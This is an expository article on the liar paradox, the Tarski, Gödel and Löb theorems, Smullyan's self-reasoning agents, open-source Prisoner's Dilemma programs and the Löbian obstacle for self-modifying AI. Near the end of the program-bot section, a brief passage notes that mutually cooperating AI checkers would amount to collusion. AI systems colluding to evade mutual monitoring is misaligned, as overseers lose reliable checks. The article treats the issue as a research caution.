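# The liar paradox and agents that reason about themselves

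## The liar sentence, and the theorems of Tarski and Gödel

The liar paradox is the contradiction that follows from the sentence "This sentence is false." Greek philosophers knew it in the fourth century BC, medieval logicians studied it among their *insolubilia*, and philosophers still disagree about where the reasoning goes wrong. In the 1930s logicians used the same construction to prove theorems. Alfred Tarski showed that a consistent theory of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own language. Kurt Gödel replaced truth with provability and showed that any such theory leaves some questions about numbers open. Later authors used belief and probability instead. Each substitution yields a limit on what a reasoner can consistently hold about its own reasoning. These limits apply equally to a person and to a computer program that must decide whether to trust its successor.

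### The paradox

Let F be the sentence "F is false". If F is true, then what it says is the case, so F is false. If F is false, then that is exactly what it says, so F is true. F is therefore true if and only if it is false. Under the ordinary assumption that every sentence is either true or false, which logicians call bivalence, F is both.

The liar sentence can't be dismissed as one odd sentence, because in classical logic a contradiction proves everything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* gives a short derivation. "F and not F" implies F. Then "F or 1 + 1 = 3" follows, since an "or" needs only one true side. But "F and not F" also implies "not F", which rules out the left side and leaves 1 + 1 = 3.

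Epimenides, a Cretan of about 600 BC who is often credited with the paradox, supposedly said that Cretans are always liars. If a liar is someone whose every statement is false, the remark cannot be true, because Epimenides was himself a Cretan. But it can be false without contradiction, provided that some Cretan, not necessarily Epimenides, at some time said something true. The remark becomes paradoxical only if everything else Cretans ever said was false, and Bertrand Russell added that condition when he retold the story in 1908. The Epistle to Titus quotes the line to disparage Cretans, with no hint of a puzzle.

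The true paradox goes back to Eubulides of Miletus, a member of the school of Megara in the fourth century BC. The ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, in the text at the Perseus Digital Library, lists The Liar (in Greek, *pseudomenos*) among Eubulides' arguments but does not give its wording. In the version known from other sources, a man says that he is lying, and the question is whether he speaks the truth. He is talking only about himself, so the existence of an honest countryman would not resolve the paradox. The Stoic Chrysippus wrote six papyrus rolls on the problem, all of which are lost.

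### How a sentence of arithmetic can speak of itself

One suspect is the word "this", or the trick of giving a sentence a name that occurs inside it. But "this sentence is not in Italian" uses the same trick and is plainly true. The American philosopher W. V. Quine also found a liar that does without the word:

"Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation.

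The part in quotation marks is a phrase, not a full sentence. The whole line says that writing the phrase's quotation in front of the phrase produces a falsehood. Doing this produces the same line. The line therefore ascribes falsehood to itself by describing how to build a sentence, without using words like "this sentence".

Quine's device needs a way to quote and an operation that joins a phrase to its own quotation. Arithmetic can supply both. In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules of proof, such that a machine can check whether a string of symbols is an axiom and whether a sequence of strings is a proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual axioms for the whole numbers. PA has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and infinitely many induction axioms, one for each property its language can express. An induction axiom says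 that if 0 has the property, and the property always passes from a number to the next, then every number has it. Removing the induction axioms leaves a much weaker theory, Robinson arithmetic.

PA is about numbers, so Gödel gave each sentence a number in order to express claims about sentences in PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* gives a small example in which each symbol has a number, such as 1 for "0" and 5 for "=". The sentence 0 = 0 then becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of the first three primes gives 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Since a number has only one prime factorisation, the sentence can also be recovered mechanically from 2430.

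The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the number that encodes the sentence φ, and it serves the same purpose as quotation marks. Proofs are sequences of sentences, so they get numbers too. "The number n encodes a proof of the sentence with number m" is then a statement about two numbers, and PA can prove or refute each particular case by calculation.

The result that turns this into self-reference is the diagonal lemma. For any property A that a theory such as PA can express, there is a sentence D for which the theory proves

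D ↔ A(⌜D⌝),

where ↔ means "if and only if". In other words, D is provably equivalent to the claim that D itself has the property A.

The proof, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives in full, is Quine's trick carried out with numbers. Some numbers encode a formula with a blank in it, such as "x is even". For such a number n, let d(n) be the number of the sentence produced by filling the blank in formula n with the numeral for n. The function d is computable, so PA can express it and verify its values. Now let B(x) be the formula "d(x) has the property A", and let k be the number of that formula. Filling its blank with the numeral for k produces a sentence D, which says that d(k) has the property A. By the definition of d, d(k) is the number of D itself. PA can verify that d(k) = ⌜D⌝, so it proves D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

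The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns that the lemma guarantees only that D and A(⌜D⌝) have the same truth value, not that they mean the same thing. It is a figure of speech to say that a sentence "says of itself" that it is unprovable. The theorems below require only the equivalence.

### Truth: Tarski's theorem

Suppose someone claims to have a formula True(x) that picks out the true sentences of a theory's own language. Tarski's test for such a claim was that the theory should prove, for every sentence φ,

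φ ↔ True(⌜φ⌝).

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The same schema seems obviously correct for every other sentence.

The diagonal lemma, applied to the property "not true", gives a sentence L for which the theory proves L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), where ¬ means "not". Tarski's schema, applied to the same sentence, gives L ↔ True(⌜L⌝). The theory therefore proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), a contradiction. So any theory that contains basic arithmetic and proves every instance of the schema is inconsistent. This is Tarski's theorem on the undefinability of truth. The self-reference, which was open to suspicion in ordinary language, is here constructed within arithmetic, so nobody can forbid it without giving up addition and multiplication.

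### Provability: Gödel's theorems

Unlike truth, provability is something arithmetic can define. Write □φ for "φ is provable in the theory", which in arithmetical terms means that some number encodes a proof of φ. The diagonal lemma, applied to "not provable", yields a sentence G with

G ↔ ¬□G.

G does not reproduce the liar's contradiction. Suppose the theory proves G. The proof can be checked within the theory, so the theory also proves □G. But from G it proves ¬□G, so it is inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G.

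Suppose instead that the theory proves ¬G. Then it proves □G, that is, that some number encodes a proof of G. The previous paragraph showed that no number does, and for each number, the theory can prove that the number encodes no such proof. It is bizarre for a theory to prove that such a number exists while ruling out every number individually, but this is not a formal contradiction, so Gödel needed an extra assumption to exclude it. It is enough to assume that the theory is 1-consistent, which means roughly that it never proves a false statement of the form "there is a number that passes such-and-such a mechanical check".

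So G is neither provable nor refutable. G is true, because it is equivalent to the statement that G has no proof, and it has none. G does not lead to a contradiction as the liar sentence does, because the liar argument needs both directions of Tarski's schema and provability does not supply both. If the theory proves φ, it also proves that φ is provable, but it does not in general prove "if φ is provable, then φ".

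The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference* (2008) makes the connection to Tarski precise. If arithmetic were complete, so that it proved or refuted every one of its sentences, and also free of the bizarre behaviour just described, it would prove φ ↔ □φ for every φ. Provability would then meet Tarski's test for a truth predicate, and Tarski's theorem rules that out. Gödel found the result in a similar way. In 1930 he was trying to use arithmetic to prove the consistency of a stronger theory. He needed a notion of truth, ran into the liar paradox, and concluded that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Since it can define its own provability, truth and provability must differ.

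The first incompleteness theorem in its modern form says that a theory is incomplete if it meets these conditions:

- A machine can recognise its axioms.
- It contains at least Robinson arithmetic, or can translate it into its own terms.
- It is consistent.

Consistency alone suffices because J. Barkley Rosser in 1936 replaced G with a sentence equivalent to the claim that for every proof of it there is a proof of its negation with a smaller number. The theorem's other conditions matter too. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that the set of all true sentences of arithmetic is complete, but no machine can recognise its members, so it gives no method of proof. A theory of addition without multiplication is also complete. The theorem does not show that any truth is unprovable in an absolute sense, since one can add G as an axiom and prove it in one line. The enlarged theory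 then has a new unprovable sentence of the same kind.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from formalizing the first half of the argument, which showed that if the theory is consistent, then it does not prove G. That reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside the theory. Let Con be the arithmetical sentence ¬□(0 = 1), which says that the theory is consistent. The theory then proves Con → ¬□G, and hence Con → G. If it also proved Con, it would prove G, which no consistent theory does. So a consistent theory with enough arithmetic does not prove its own consistency.

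"Enough" here means somewhat more than Robinson arithmetic, including a limited form of induction. The formula □ must also closely match the ordinary notion of proof, since such a theory can prove a consistency statement built from Rosser's modified notion. Other theories can prove PA consistent, as Gerhard Gentzen did in 1936 using a principle of induction that goes beyond PA.

The theorem applies to any reasoner whose conclusions are the theorems of such a theory. It would naturally express confidence in its own proofs with the soundness schema, which consists of the statement □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Because the theory refutes 0 = 1, the instance where φ is 0 = 1 implies Con. So a consistent theory cannot prove the whole schema for itself. Löb's theorem later established exactly which instances it can prove.

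### Ways out of the liar

Gödel's sentence does not lead to a contradiction because a sentence can be true without being provable. The same explanation does not resolve the liar paradox, which concerns truth itself, and English contains the word "true". Resolving it therefore requires rejecting an assumption or a step in the argument.

Tarski replaced the single truth predicate with a hierarchy of languages. The base language has no word for truth. A second language, the metalanguage, has a truth predicate that applies only to sentences of the base language, a third has one for sentences of the second, and so on. No sentence can apply a truth predicate to itself, so the liar cannot arise. This works for formal languages, and logicians use it routinely, but it fails badly as an account of how people talk. The American philosopher Saul Kripke objected that two friends may each say that everything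 the other says is true. Each remark would then have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible, yet the exchange is ordinary. The liar also returns if one may speak of sentences "true at some level", because one can then say "This sentence is not true at any level". A defender of the hierarchy must therefore explain why nobody can say this.

Kripke's own theory, from 1975, keeps one truth predicate and lets it have gaps. The construction starts with a language in which no sentence has been classified as true or false. The first stage classifies the sentences that do not mention truth, so "snow is white" is counted as true. The next stage adds "'snow is white' is true", and the one after that adds the sentence saying that this second sentence is true. The process eventually reaches a fixed point, where another stage would add nothing. There, φ and "φ is true" have the same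 status. The liar sentence is never classified, because its status depends on itself. It is therefore neither true nor false, so bivalence fails.

The objection to this is called revenge. Consider the sentence U, "this sentence is not true". Someone who puts U in the gap grants that it is not true. But that is what U says, so U is true. The contradiction does not appear within Kripke's formal language, because the language cannot truly state that the liar is not true. That statement is the liar itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011, revised July 2026), the theory cannot accurately state its own solution. One can add a new expression, "determinately true", and report that the liar is not determinately true, but then the sentence "this sentence is not determinately true" raises the same problem. The philosopher Hartry Field answers with an infinite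 series of ever stronger "determinately" operators, which postpones the difficulty at each step and looks much like Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

Graham Priest, the best-known defender of true contradictions, accepts the conclusion of the liar argument. On this view, called dialetheism, the liar is both true and false. Priest rejects the rule that a contradiction proves everything, so the liar does not prove that 1 + 1 = 3. His logic keeps "φ or not φ" for every φ, and it can express that the liar is both true and false without undermining the theory. Critics reply that it has difficulty expressing that an ordinary sentence is *only* true.

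A paradox named after the logician Haskell Curry is, arguably, the more serious threat. Let C be "if C is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose C is true. Then what it says holds, and since C is true by supposition, 1 = 0. That reasoning shows that if C is true, then 1 = 0, which is C itself. So C is true, and 1 = 0. At no point does the argument pass through a contradiction, so tolerance of contradictions does nothing to stop it. The dialetheist has to weaken the word "if" as well, and how to do that is a matter of dispute. (The same argument with "provable" in place of "true" is the core of Löb's theorem.)

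None of these positions is generally accepted. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry surveys several others, including theories on which the meaning of "true" shifts with context partway through the argument, and theories that change how premises may combine in a proof. Much recent work treats revenge as the central problem. In 2020, Julien Murzi and Lorenzo Rossi proposed a general recipe for revenge paradoxes and argued that the main non-classical theories fail to characterise either the paradoxical sentences or the unparadoxical ones. In 2024, Kentaro Fujimoto and Volker Halbach proposed a theory that keeps classical logic and has an explicit predicate for "determinate". It proves that liar sentences are not determinate, which Kripke's language could not do.

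Restricting Tarski's schema to sentences for which truth behaves normally also has a drawback. Suppose a classical theory proves H(⌜φ⌝) → (φ ↔ True(⌜φ⌝)) for every sentence φ, where H can be read as "healthy". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence C* equivalent to "C* is not both healthy and true". If C* were healthy, Tarski's schema would hold for it, and C* would be true if and only if it was not true. So the theory proves that C* is not healthy, and therefore that C* is not both healthy and true. This is equivalent to C*, so the theory proves C* as well. Adding the rule that whatever the theory proves is healthy would therefore make it inconsistent.

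## Reasoners with beliefs about themselves: Hofstadter, Löb and Smullyan

Gödel's theorems concern formal theories. Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, extended them to minds by analogy in his popular book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In the 1980s, the logician Raymond Smullyan did so more strictly. He replaced "the theory proves" with "the reasoner believes" and checked which proofs still worked. Many do, including the proof of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

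### Strange loops

Hofstadter begins with the Epimenides paradox and Quine's version of the liar. He coined the verb "to quine" for writing a phrase's quotation in front of the phrase, and he builds the Gödel sentence by the numerical counterpart. (Programmers borrowed the word: a quine is a program that prints its own source code.)

Hofstadter defines a strange loop as a path that moves steadily up or down through the levels of a hierarchy and still ends where it started. For example, a canon in Bach's *Musical Offering* climbs a whole tone at each repetition and is back in its original key after six. Hofstadter's central example is the Gödel sentence, a statement about whole numbers that, through Gödel's coding, is also a statement about the theory in which it is written.

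Hofstadter proposes that the self is a loop of this kind. Neurons fire at the bottom level of a brain, and their activity forms higher-level patterns that stand for things in the world. He calls these patterns symbols, and one of them stands for the person whose brain it is. That symbol consists only of firing neurons, but it affects what the person does, and so which neurons fire next.

The analogy explains how a system made of meaningless parts can represent itself without an inner observer, but it does not explain awareness. A program that prints its own code refers to itself, and so in a sense does the Gödel sentence, but neither is aware of anything. Hofstadter agrees that bare self-reference is not enough. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007) he discusses a video camera pointed at its own screen, which has feedback but no self, because it does not sort what it records into categories. Most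 of the explanation must then come from the categories, which Gödel's theorem does not address. The analogy is also loose because the loop in the brain is causal, whereas the Gödel sentence has no influence on what its theory proves.

### Lucas's argument

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. Any consistent machine that proves theorems of arithmetic has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the machine cannot prove. According to Lucas, a human mathematician can see that the sentence is true, so the mathematician cannot be any such machine.

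The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that the sentence is true. The mathematician can show that it is true *if* the machine is consistent, but the machine can prove this too. To conclude that the sentence is true, the mathematician must know that the machine is consistent, and nobody has a way to find that out for a machine as complicated as a brain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, before Lucas's paper appeared.

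Hofstadter's main reply to Lucas grants that a person can always outdo a theory by adding its Gödel sentence. A program can do the same, and can repeat the step endlessly for each enlarged theory. The person can then survey the whole infinite series and add one more sentence. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* describes the same process with consistency statements. Its stages are numbered by the ordinals, which continue the counting past all the finite numbers. The process stops at the Church–Kleene ordinal, where the theory's language can no longer describe the combined theory. No mechanical rule supplies names for all the stages below that ordinal. Hofstadter infers that people, too, eventually lose track of how to apply Gödel's construction and then have no advantage over the machine.

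He also repeats the philosopher C. H. Whiteley's sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it consistently, yet nobody concludes that Lucas's mind is of a lower kind. Another reply is that neurons may obey physical laws without exception while the person holds contradictory beliefs, so the person's beliefs need not match what the hardware computes.

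In a 1951 lecture that *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* quotes, Gödel concluded more cautiously that nobody can consistently say both that he perceives all the axioms of a definite system to be correct and that they contain all of mathematics. A mind could therefore still be a machine, provided that it cannot recognise its own axioms as correct.

Hofstadter always held that machines could think in principle, but for decades he expected thinking machines to be a very long way off. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue refuted this in 1997. In interviews in 2023 he said that large language models had overturned his beliefs about AI, that he expected machines to surpass people soon, and that the prospect frightened him. He was also puzzled that networks whose signals travel in only one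 direction could perform so well, because he had thought loops were essential.

### Löb's theorem

Lucas's argument needs someone to confirm that a machine is consistent, which raises the question of how far a theory can prove that its own proofs are reliable. The answer came from a problem that the logician Leon Henkin posed in 1952. The diagonal lemma yields a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability (H ↔ □H), and Henkin asked whether H is provable. Unlike Gödel's sentence, which would be false if it were provable, H would be true if provable and false if not, so thinking about its meaning doesn't settle the question.

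Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, showed that Henkin's sentence H is provable. His more general theorem states that if a theory such as PA proves □φ → φ, it already proves φ. Löb had first applied the method only to H, and the paper's referee suggested both the general form and the corresponding paradox in ordinary language.

That is Curry's paradox, which logicians often tell with "Santa Claus exists" in place of 1 = 0. Let S be "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." If S is true, then Santa Claus exists. This conditional is S itself, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus exists.

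Löb's proof puts "provable" in place of "true". This removes a step that the paradox takes for granted, because a theory cannot in general pass from "S is provable" to S. Three facts about provability fill part of the gap:

1. If the theory proves φ, it proves □φ.
2. The theory proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). That is, anyone with proofs of "if φ, then ψ" and of φ can join them into a proof of ψ.
3. The theory proves □φ → □□φ, which is the first fact stated inside the theory.

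Löb's conditions are a simpler version of the ones David Hilbert and Paul Bernays used in 1939, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. The first two are easy to check for PA, but checking the third takes about a dozen pages.

Now assume that the theory proves □φ → φ. It then proves each line of the following table.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → φ) | diagonal lemma |
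| 2 | S → (□S → φ) | line 1 |
| 3 | □(S → (□S → φ)) | line 2, condition 1 |
| 4 | □S → □(□S → φ) | line 3, condition 2 |
| 5 | □S → (□□S → □φ) | line 4, condition 2 |
| 6 | □S → □□S | condition 3 |
| 7 | □S → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □S → φ | lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | S | lines 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □S | line 10, condition 1 |
| 12 | φ | lines 9 and 11 |

The first seven lines hold for any φ, including "Santa Claus exists". They show only that if S is provable, so is φ. The argument uses the assumption only at line 8 and cannot continue without it.

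The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is 0 = 1. A theory that proves its own consistency proves ¬□(0 = 1), which is logically equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, it then proves 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem also determines which instances of the soundness schema, □φ → φ, a theory can prove. The theory proves an instance only when it proves φ, and the instance is then trivial, because any conditional with φ as its consequent follows from φ. For example, PA proves "if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in PA, then it is true" only if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture.

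PA can prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. Adding this formula to the basic rules for □ gives a logic called GL, for Gödel and Löb. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL includes every general fact about provability that is expressible in this notation and that PA can prove.

### Smullyan's reasoners

The three conditions don't mention axioms or proofs. Even the property of being a sentence satisfies them, as an exercise in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows. Löb's argument therefore works for anything that meets the conditions and allows the self-referential sentence S. Smullyan's 1986 paper *Logicians who reason about themselves* applied the argument to belief, reading □φ as "I believe φ".

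Smullyan graded his imaginary reasoners by how much they believe about their own beliefs. Each type includes the previous one:

- **Type 1** believes every tautology (every sentence that is true by propositional logic alone), and believes q whenever it believes p and "if p, then q".
- **Type 2** also believes that its beliefs are closed under this rule.
- **Type 3** also believes that it believes p, whenever it believes p.
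- **Type 4** also believes that it has this last trait.

The beliefs of a type 4 reasoner satisfy Löb's three conditions. Condition 1 corresponds to the trait that type 3 adds, condition 2 to what type 2 believes, and condition 3 to what type 4 believes.

Smullyan created self-reference with an island where knights make only true statements and knaves only false ones. If a native asserts p, then the native is a knight if and only if p is true. In *Forever Undecided* (1987), a native tells a visiting reasoner, "You will never believe that I am a knight." If k stands for "the native is a knight", this amounts to k ↔ ¬□k, so the native has in effect said, "You will never believe this sentence."

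Suppose the visitor is of type 4 and believes the rules of the island. She can reason, "If I ever believe k, I will believe that I believe k. But from the native's statement I will also conclude that I do not believe k, so I will be inconsistent." She therefore believes that if she is consistent, she will never believe k.

If she also believes that she is consistent, she concludes that she will never believe k. That is what the native said, so she concludes that he is a knight, which means she believes k. Being of type 4, she also believes that she believes k, which contradicts her conclusion that she never will. Her beliefs are now inconsistent, though they may have been consistent before she added the belief in her own consistency.

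A consistent visitor of type 4 who has no opinion about her own consistency avoids the trap. She never believes k, so the native's statement is true, and any bystander who knows that she is consistent can work out that he is a knight. She will also never believe that he is a knave if she is what Smullyan calls stable, meaning that whenever she believes that she believes something, she does believe it. If she took him for a knave, she would believe his statement false, and so believe that she believes k. By stability she would then believe k as well. She therefore never decides whether he is a knight or a knave, which explains the book's title.

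Overconfidence can lead even a reasoner with much less self-knowledge into error. Smullyan calls a reasoner conceited if, for every p, it believes "if I believe p, then p is true". A conceited reasoner of type 1 who hears the native's statement argues, "If he is a knave, I will believe that he is a knight, and I am never wrong, so he is a knight." It therefore believes that he is a knight, which makes his statement false and the belief mistaken. This reasoner has made a single error, but a conceited reasoner of type 4 becomes inconsistent.

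In these terms, Löb's theorem says that a type 4 reasoner with access to the right self-referential sentences believes "if I believe p, then p" only when it already believes p. The theorem can also help a reasoner. Suppose a treatment works if the patient believes it will. A type 4 patient who knows this believes an instance of □p → p, so by Löb's theorem she believes the treatment will work, and it does.

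No human is of type 4, or even type 1. There are infinitely many tautologies, and *Forever Undecided* concedes that believing them all would require something like immortality. A person who ran into the contradiction would also probably begin to doubt the rules of the island. The theorems apply more directly to a program that derives its conclusions mechanically and keeps them all.

### Logics of knowledge and belief

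Economists and computer scientists use formal logics that idealise agents to about this degree. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, assumes that what an agent knows is true, and that an agent who does not know something knows that it does not know it (negative introspection). The usual logic of belief, KD45, assumes that an agent's beliefs are consistent and that the agent is right about what it does and does not believe. Both assume that agents know or believe all the logic's theorems.

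Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, showed that four standard systems become inconsistent when such agents can also form sentences like Löb's S. Positive introspection, the principle that an agent who knows or believes something also knows or believes that it does, is the same as condition 3.

| System | Subject | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | knowledge | truth and negative introspection together imply positive introspection |
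| S4, proposed by Jaakko Hintikka | knowledge | it assumes truth and positive introspection |
| KD45 | belief | it assumes consistency and positive introspection |
| Kraus and Lehmann's system | both | its knowledge part is S5, and its belief part has consistency and implies positive introspection |

KD45 fails in the same way as Smullyan's visitor. Its axioms include the agent's consistency, so the agent believes that it is consistent, and by Löb's theorem the agent then believes a contradiction.

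None of these systems is inconsistent as normally used, because the diagonal lemma does not hold for their languages. Ahrenbach replies that people can reason about self-referential sentences, so a logic of human-like agents should allow them. He adds that logicians already admit self-reference when they define common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if it is true and everyone knows that it is common knowledge. This example supports his argument less than it seems to, because the defined notion never falls under a negation or in an if-clause, and S5 remains consistent when logicians add common knowledge to it. The trouble with Löb's S comes from having the self-reference in the if-clause.

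Ahrenbach's two replacement systems keep the principles that knowledge is true and belief is consistent. They drop both kinds of introspection, so an agent may know or believe something without knowing or believing that it does. In place of introspection, they use a weaker link between belief and knowledge. In the first system, an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. The second requires only that the agent does not *know* that it fails to know φ. Löb's theorem cannot be derived in either system.

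This protects belief from Löb's argument, but knowledge still leads to a contradiction. Let λ be "I do not know λ". If the agent knows λ, then λ is true, so the agent does not know it. Hence the agent does not know λ. That is λ, so the logic has proved λ. Both systems keep the rule that agents know whatever the logic proves, so the agent knows λ. This argument does not use introspection, and it is a version of the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. Avoiding it requires giving up the rule that whatever is known is true, the rule that agents know all theorems, or the sentence λ.

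### Two programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem can also be useful, as it was to the patient. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They might score 2 each if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 3 and the other player −1. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so ordinary game theory predicts that both defect. The prediction can change if the players are programs that read each other's source code before they choose. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will both cooperate, but the program will defect against one that differs from it by a single space.

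FairBot is less rigid. It cooperates if it can prove in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise it defects. Mihály Bárász and five colleagues showed in 2014 that two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other. The mathematician Lionel Levine gives a short argument in *Math for AI Safety* (2026), where φ is the statement "both copies cooperate". If PA proves φ, each copy will find the proof it is looking for and cooperate. PA can verify this fact about the two programs, so PA proves □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves φ, and both copies cooperate. If PA proves only true statements about what programs do, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

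This FairBot may search forever. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, therefore studied a version that searches only proofs of at most k symbols and defects if it finds none. The argument still works for large enough k, by Critch's bounded form of Löb's theorem. Let φ(k) be a statement about the number k, and suppose the theory proves that, for all k above some number, φ(k) holds if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then for every sufficiently large k, φ(k) has such a proof. This is surprising, because one would expect a proof that the other program finds a proof of k symbols to need more than k symbols itself. It can be shorter because it can describe the search without carrying it out, and writing down k takes only about log k symbols.

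In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the bounded theorem for a specific proof system based on PA and checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. They confirmed that two copies of the bounded program, which they call DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), cooperate for every large enough k. The proof gives no explicit threshold for k, and Levine lists finding one as an open problem.

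Löb's theorem can be used to prove mutual defection as well as mutual cooperation. Swapping the two actions in DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same argument then shows that two copies of CupodBot defect against each other. Duclaux and colleagues also solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Because each program is the other with the actions swapped, they must play opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

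Löb's theorem helps when an outcome depends on a proof search succeeding, but outcomes that depend on a search failing are harder. One of the programs, CupodTrollBot, defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot and otherwise cooperates. It cooperates with DupocBot because its search fails. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof of at most k symbols that a search through proofs of up to k symbols finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues relate this to a finite version of the second incompleteness theorem, which concerns the length of the shortest proof that a system has no contradiction of length n or less. Logicians know a lower bound of n raised to some small positive power, but they do not know whether about n symbols suffice. It is therefore still unknown whether DupocBot cooperates with CupodTrollBot.

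The same researchers simulated populations of eight such programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. When all programs could read each other's code, every simulated population ended in full cooperation, assuming that DupocBot fails to find the proof in two unresolved pairings. On the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent did. Duclaux and colleagues treat the result partly as a warning, because some safety methods use AI systems to check one another, and cooperation between those systems would be collusion. In their experiments, giving the programs less information about each other generally reduced cooperation.

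## The Löbian obstacle: trusting a successor as strong as oneself

A program that can rewrite itself or build a successor has to decide whether to trust the new version. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this decision in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft report from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They wanted an agent design that "tiles", meaning that agents of that design approve successors with the same design and goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In the most straightforward version, Löb's theorem prevents this, a difficulty they called the Löbian obstacle.

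Their agents approve a change only if they can prove that it is safe. In his post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which announced the report, Yudkowsky explains why testing might not be enough. A test leaves some chance of error, and those chances add up over many self-modifications. If each of a million changes carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk, and computer chips are predictable enough for proofs about them to be useful.

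### The parent's argument

Let A1 be the parent and A0 the offspring it is thinking of building. Both have the same goal G, such as that a greenhouse never freezes. Both prove theorems in the same theory T, which contains PA and some facts about the greenhouse. Each agent performs an act b only after proving in T that b → G, meaning that if the agent performs b, the goal is achieved.

A1 cannot check A0 by working out what it will do, because A0 is worth building mainly because it finds plans A1 would miss. The report calls this the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who pointed out that authors can't say what characters much cleverer than themselves would do. A1 may therefore prove general statements about all of A0's actions, such as that the motors never start without a valid proof, but it should not need to know which actions A0 will choose.

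A1 would naturally argue like this:

1. If I build A0, it will perform some act b.
2. A0 performs b only if T proves b → G.
3. So T proves b → G.
4. If T proves b → G, then b → G is true.
5. A0 performs b, so G is achieved.

A1 can establish the first two lines by reading A0's code, and the third follows. The fourth is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, T proves that instance for a particular b only if it already proves b → G. To get past line 4, A1 would therefore need a separate proof of b → G for every act open to A0. For an act such as turning off the heating in January, it could prove this only by showing that A0 will never perform the act, so A1 would have to predict A0 after all.

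A person who trusts T would accept the argument at once. A1 also uses T for all its own decisions, yet it cannot approve a copy of itself.

### Why weaker successors don't solve the problem

A1 can approve an offspring whose theory is weaker than its own. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the schema for T+1, and so on. An agent that uses T+5 can prove line 4 for an offspring that uses T+4, and that offspring can in turn build one that uses T+3. After five generations the agent uses plain T and cannot build an offspring that uses T.

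By starting higher in the series, the first agent may be able to choose a very long chain of successors, but the chain must still end. Even if the series continues past all the finite stages, with the theories numbered by ordinals, any descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

At each step down, the successor can also prove less mathematics than the agent before it. In the hydra game, for example, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones according to fixed rules. Every strategy eventually wins. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA+1, in a form that applies the soundness schema to formulas about all numbers, can prove the general statement because it can rely on PA's proofs for the individual heights.

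### What a solution should provide

The report raises four demands that a full solution should meet:

- An agent can build a successor, which can build another, without end.
- No theory in the chain falls below a fixed level of strength.
- An agent can rely on proofs in its own theory wherever they turn up.
- An agent that has proved that it can prove φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on concludes that φ(n) holds for every n.

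Yudkowsky and Herreshoff give two constructions that meet the first two demands. Löb's theorem rules out the third in full generality. Suppose an agent builds an assistant that searches for proofs, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. The agent knows that φ is provable, but it cannot conclude φ until it checks every line of the proof.

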